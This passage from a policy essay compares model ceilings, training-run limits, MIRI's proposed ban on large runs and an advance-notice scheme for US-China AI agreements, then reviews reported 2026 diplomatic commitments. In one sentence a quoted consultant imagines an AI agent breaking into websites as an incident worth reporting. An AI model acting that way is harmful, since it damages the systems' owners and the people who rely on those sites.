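These times show that deleting a model gives a rival little advantage. Suppose a state with four models must delete one to meet a ceiling of three, and inspectors watch an engineer wipe every listed copy. If the state has kept another copy on an unlisted drive, it can restore the model within an hour. If it has kept no copy, it can train a replacement in 29 days, or perhaps sooner because it already knows what worked. A genuine deletion therefore gains the rival about a month, whereas scrapping a missile submarine gains it years. The rival also can't tell a genuine deletion from a fake one.

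A limit on training runs avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to prove that something no longer exists. A large run takes weeks in a building full of chips, and anyone breaking the limit risks discovery throughout that time.

The weeks are useful only if the other side learns of the run in time. With monthly reports on chip use, a state could start a run just after one report and finish before the next. Weekly reports would reveal it within seven days, leaving 22 days for a response. The real margin is smaller, because a checkpoint saved on day 23, with 80% of the training done, may already be worth having. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that discovering a prohibited run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties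 ranging from closer inspection to suspended market access.

Breakout time also shrinks as states buy more chips. The same run would take just under three days on a million chips, so weekly reports would often come too late. The parties would then need continuous monitoring, or a limit on how many chips a state could use for one run.

A limit on new runs also doesn't restrict existing models. A state that carries out only its two permitted runs a year can still fine-tune the models it has, download models that others publish and steal unpublished ones. Such a limit has advantages over a ceiling on models, but it controls only how quickly new base models appear.

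### Three models against six

Suppose State A has three base models and State B has six. Both declare them honestly and write the ratio 3:6 into an agreement. B then publishes the weights of one of its models, and A downloads them. A has 200,000 chips and B has 20,000, and each chip can run 20 agents, as in the earlier calculation.

| What the parties count | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Base models trained | 3 | 6 |
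| Base models held | 4 | 6 |
| Base models that no other state has | 3 | 5 |
| Agents that could run on the released model | 4 million | 400,000 |
| Runs of 10^26 FLOP possible in a year | 25 | 2 |

The last two rows are alternatives, since a chip training a model can't serve agents at the same time. Either way, A has a large advantage that the 3:6 ratio doesn't reflect. It can run ten times as many agents on B's model as B can. If it used all its chips for training instead, it could have 28 base models of its own within a year, compared with eight for B.

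Whether A has broken the agreement depends on what the ratio covers. If it covers every model a state holds, A has one too many because it downloaded the model B published. If the parties presumed that every state held every public model, B could put A in breach just by publishing. If public models don't count, B is down to five and may train another, so it could publish old models to make room for better ones. If the ratio covers only models a state has trained, neither the release nor the download changes anything. That rule is the hardest to manipulate, but it makes the ratio a poor guide to what either state can do.

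The models may also be very unequal. If A used 10^27 FLOP for each of its three models and B used 10^25 FLOP for each of its six, A used 50 times as much compute in total (3×10^27 FLOP compared with 6×10^25).

A better agreement might compare computing power directly, but B would want to limit chips, where A is ahead, while A would rather limit models, where B is ahead. It would be hard to separate the technical arguments for one unit or another from these interests.

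### A ban on large runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes limiting the compute used in training rather than the number of models a state has. New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. States could keep using today's AI.

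This is in effect an event limit of zero, which is simpler to enforce than a limit of two because a single proven run is a violation. Nobody has to establish whether it was the state's second or third.

The MIRI researchers set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. By the estimates they use, DeepSeek's R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, so the ban would rule out new runs on the scale of either. They would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The two limits reinforce each other:

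- 16 chips × 4×10^14 = 6.4×10^15 FLOP per second
- 10^24 ÷ (6.4×10^15) ≈ 1.6×10^8 seconds, or about five years

A group that kept just within the chip limit would need about five years to reach the training limit. At a monitored site with 100,000 chips, the same run would take seven hours. Occasional visits could not be relied on to catch a run that short, so MIRI's draft gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first.

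The strongest objection to the MIRI proposal is that a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs only 1,000 chips for 29 days, would be too small for many of the methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* to detect at a hidden site. Those methods are meant for much larger workloads. MIRI's researchers can answer that they would prevent hidden sites by finding the chips first, through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. That is plausible for chips not yet made, but finding those already sold, some of them through smugglers, would be much harder.

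Another difficulty is that better algorithms could make models more dangerous without larger training runs. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research, relying on interviews and whistleblowers to expose violations. A few researchers with a new idea leave far less evidence than a data centre. According to the draft, governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. Its case rests on the view that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far too high, and a government that doesn't share that estimate has little reason to accept the restrictions.

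### Advance warning without a cap

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a more modest bargain between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above an agreed size before starting it, and the agreement would prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. Neither country would have to stop developing AI. The aim is to reduce surprise, and Daley says the agreement would cover a warning sign, "not capability itself". He accepts that longer reasoning and more efficient algorithms would make the agreed threshold a poorer guide over time.

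Daley expects secrecy to be the main difficulty. Records that show whether a run stayed below the threshold may also reveal how quickly a state can assemble computing power, or which buildings it uses for military work. A state that fears this will hand over less, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand further access. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, since software that detects a hidden run can also extract secrets from data that seems harmless. He wants the technical body that handles the records to specify in advance what each one could reveal, and to let the inspected state check what the body has kept.

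No instrument can settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgments, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, in which opponents present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

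Advance notice lengthens the warning. If a state has to announce a 29-day run 30 days before it starts, its rival has 59 days to prepare. But the rival gets the extra days only if the state complies, so Daley's bargain depends mainly on whether the declarations are complete. Inspectors can re-run samples from a declared run, but to show that no undeclared run exists, they need to account for the chips that could have carried it out. For now, a state could evade the technical methods that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes.

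A leading state may not want to give warning. Daley concedes that if a lead in AI could become permanent and decisive, the leading state would have no incentive to join. His proposal makes most sense when neither side expects to win outright, and he doesn't claim to have shown that both sides see it that way.

### The objection to counting at all

In a passage of their article that an AI model largely drafted, Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, as both approaches do. They argue that states compete over chip-hours, weights, engineers and electricity, none of which is open to "inspections or ceilings".

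They make this charge against the AI plans that the United States and China published in July 2025. That is odd, because they describe the American plan as being about winning a race and the Chinese one as being about international cooperation and a new organisation to lead it, and they don't identify a count or a cap in either. The charge fits a ceiling on models much better, as the example of A and B suggests.

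Inspectors could check chip-hours, unlike engineers and, for the most part, weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes doing this by re-running samples of the computation and taking power readings. A determined state might defeat these methods today, which is a reason to doubt a particular agreement but doesn't make chip-hours impossible to inspect.

Dodge and Hochberg would have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access instead. To show how badly governments enforce existing controls, they cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. This evidence also counts against their own policy, because export controls work only if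 officials know where the chips are, and smuggling would undermine them as it would a treaty limit. Export controls do have the advantage of not depending on China's consent or honesty.

Their argument about cheating is stronger. They believe American law would hold American companies to an agreement, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not comply. If that is right, a ceiling could leave the United States with fewer models than it wanted and China with as many as it could train. A duty to give notice of large training runs would be less risky, because the United States would lose some secrecy but could keep training. It could also stop giving notice if it caught China cheating.

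### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of the commitments the United States and China have announced requires either government to declare or limit a number of models. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), then described a continuing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American version beside the Chinese one, which differs mainly in using "AI" instead of "SI" (super intelligence). Neither passage mentions models, training runs or chips.

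The same fact sheet raised arms control, but as a separate item. According to the reprint in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), Trump called for three-way negotiations with Russia and China.

The incident channel could in time create a duty to report events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He suggests an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Negotiators would need a rule for counting incidents, but they wouldn't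 need to know how many models anyone had.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that the Chinese account contains no binding AI agreement and that the plan's contents and timetable are still unspecified.

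Trump has sent mixed signals on regulating AI. In his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine. On 20 November, after returning to Washington, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. The US government has also continued to unilaterally restrict China's access to computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

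The most specific commitment so far concerns conduct. Treasury Secretary Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A state could keep that promise however many models it had. Udinmwen pointed out a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.
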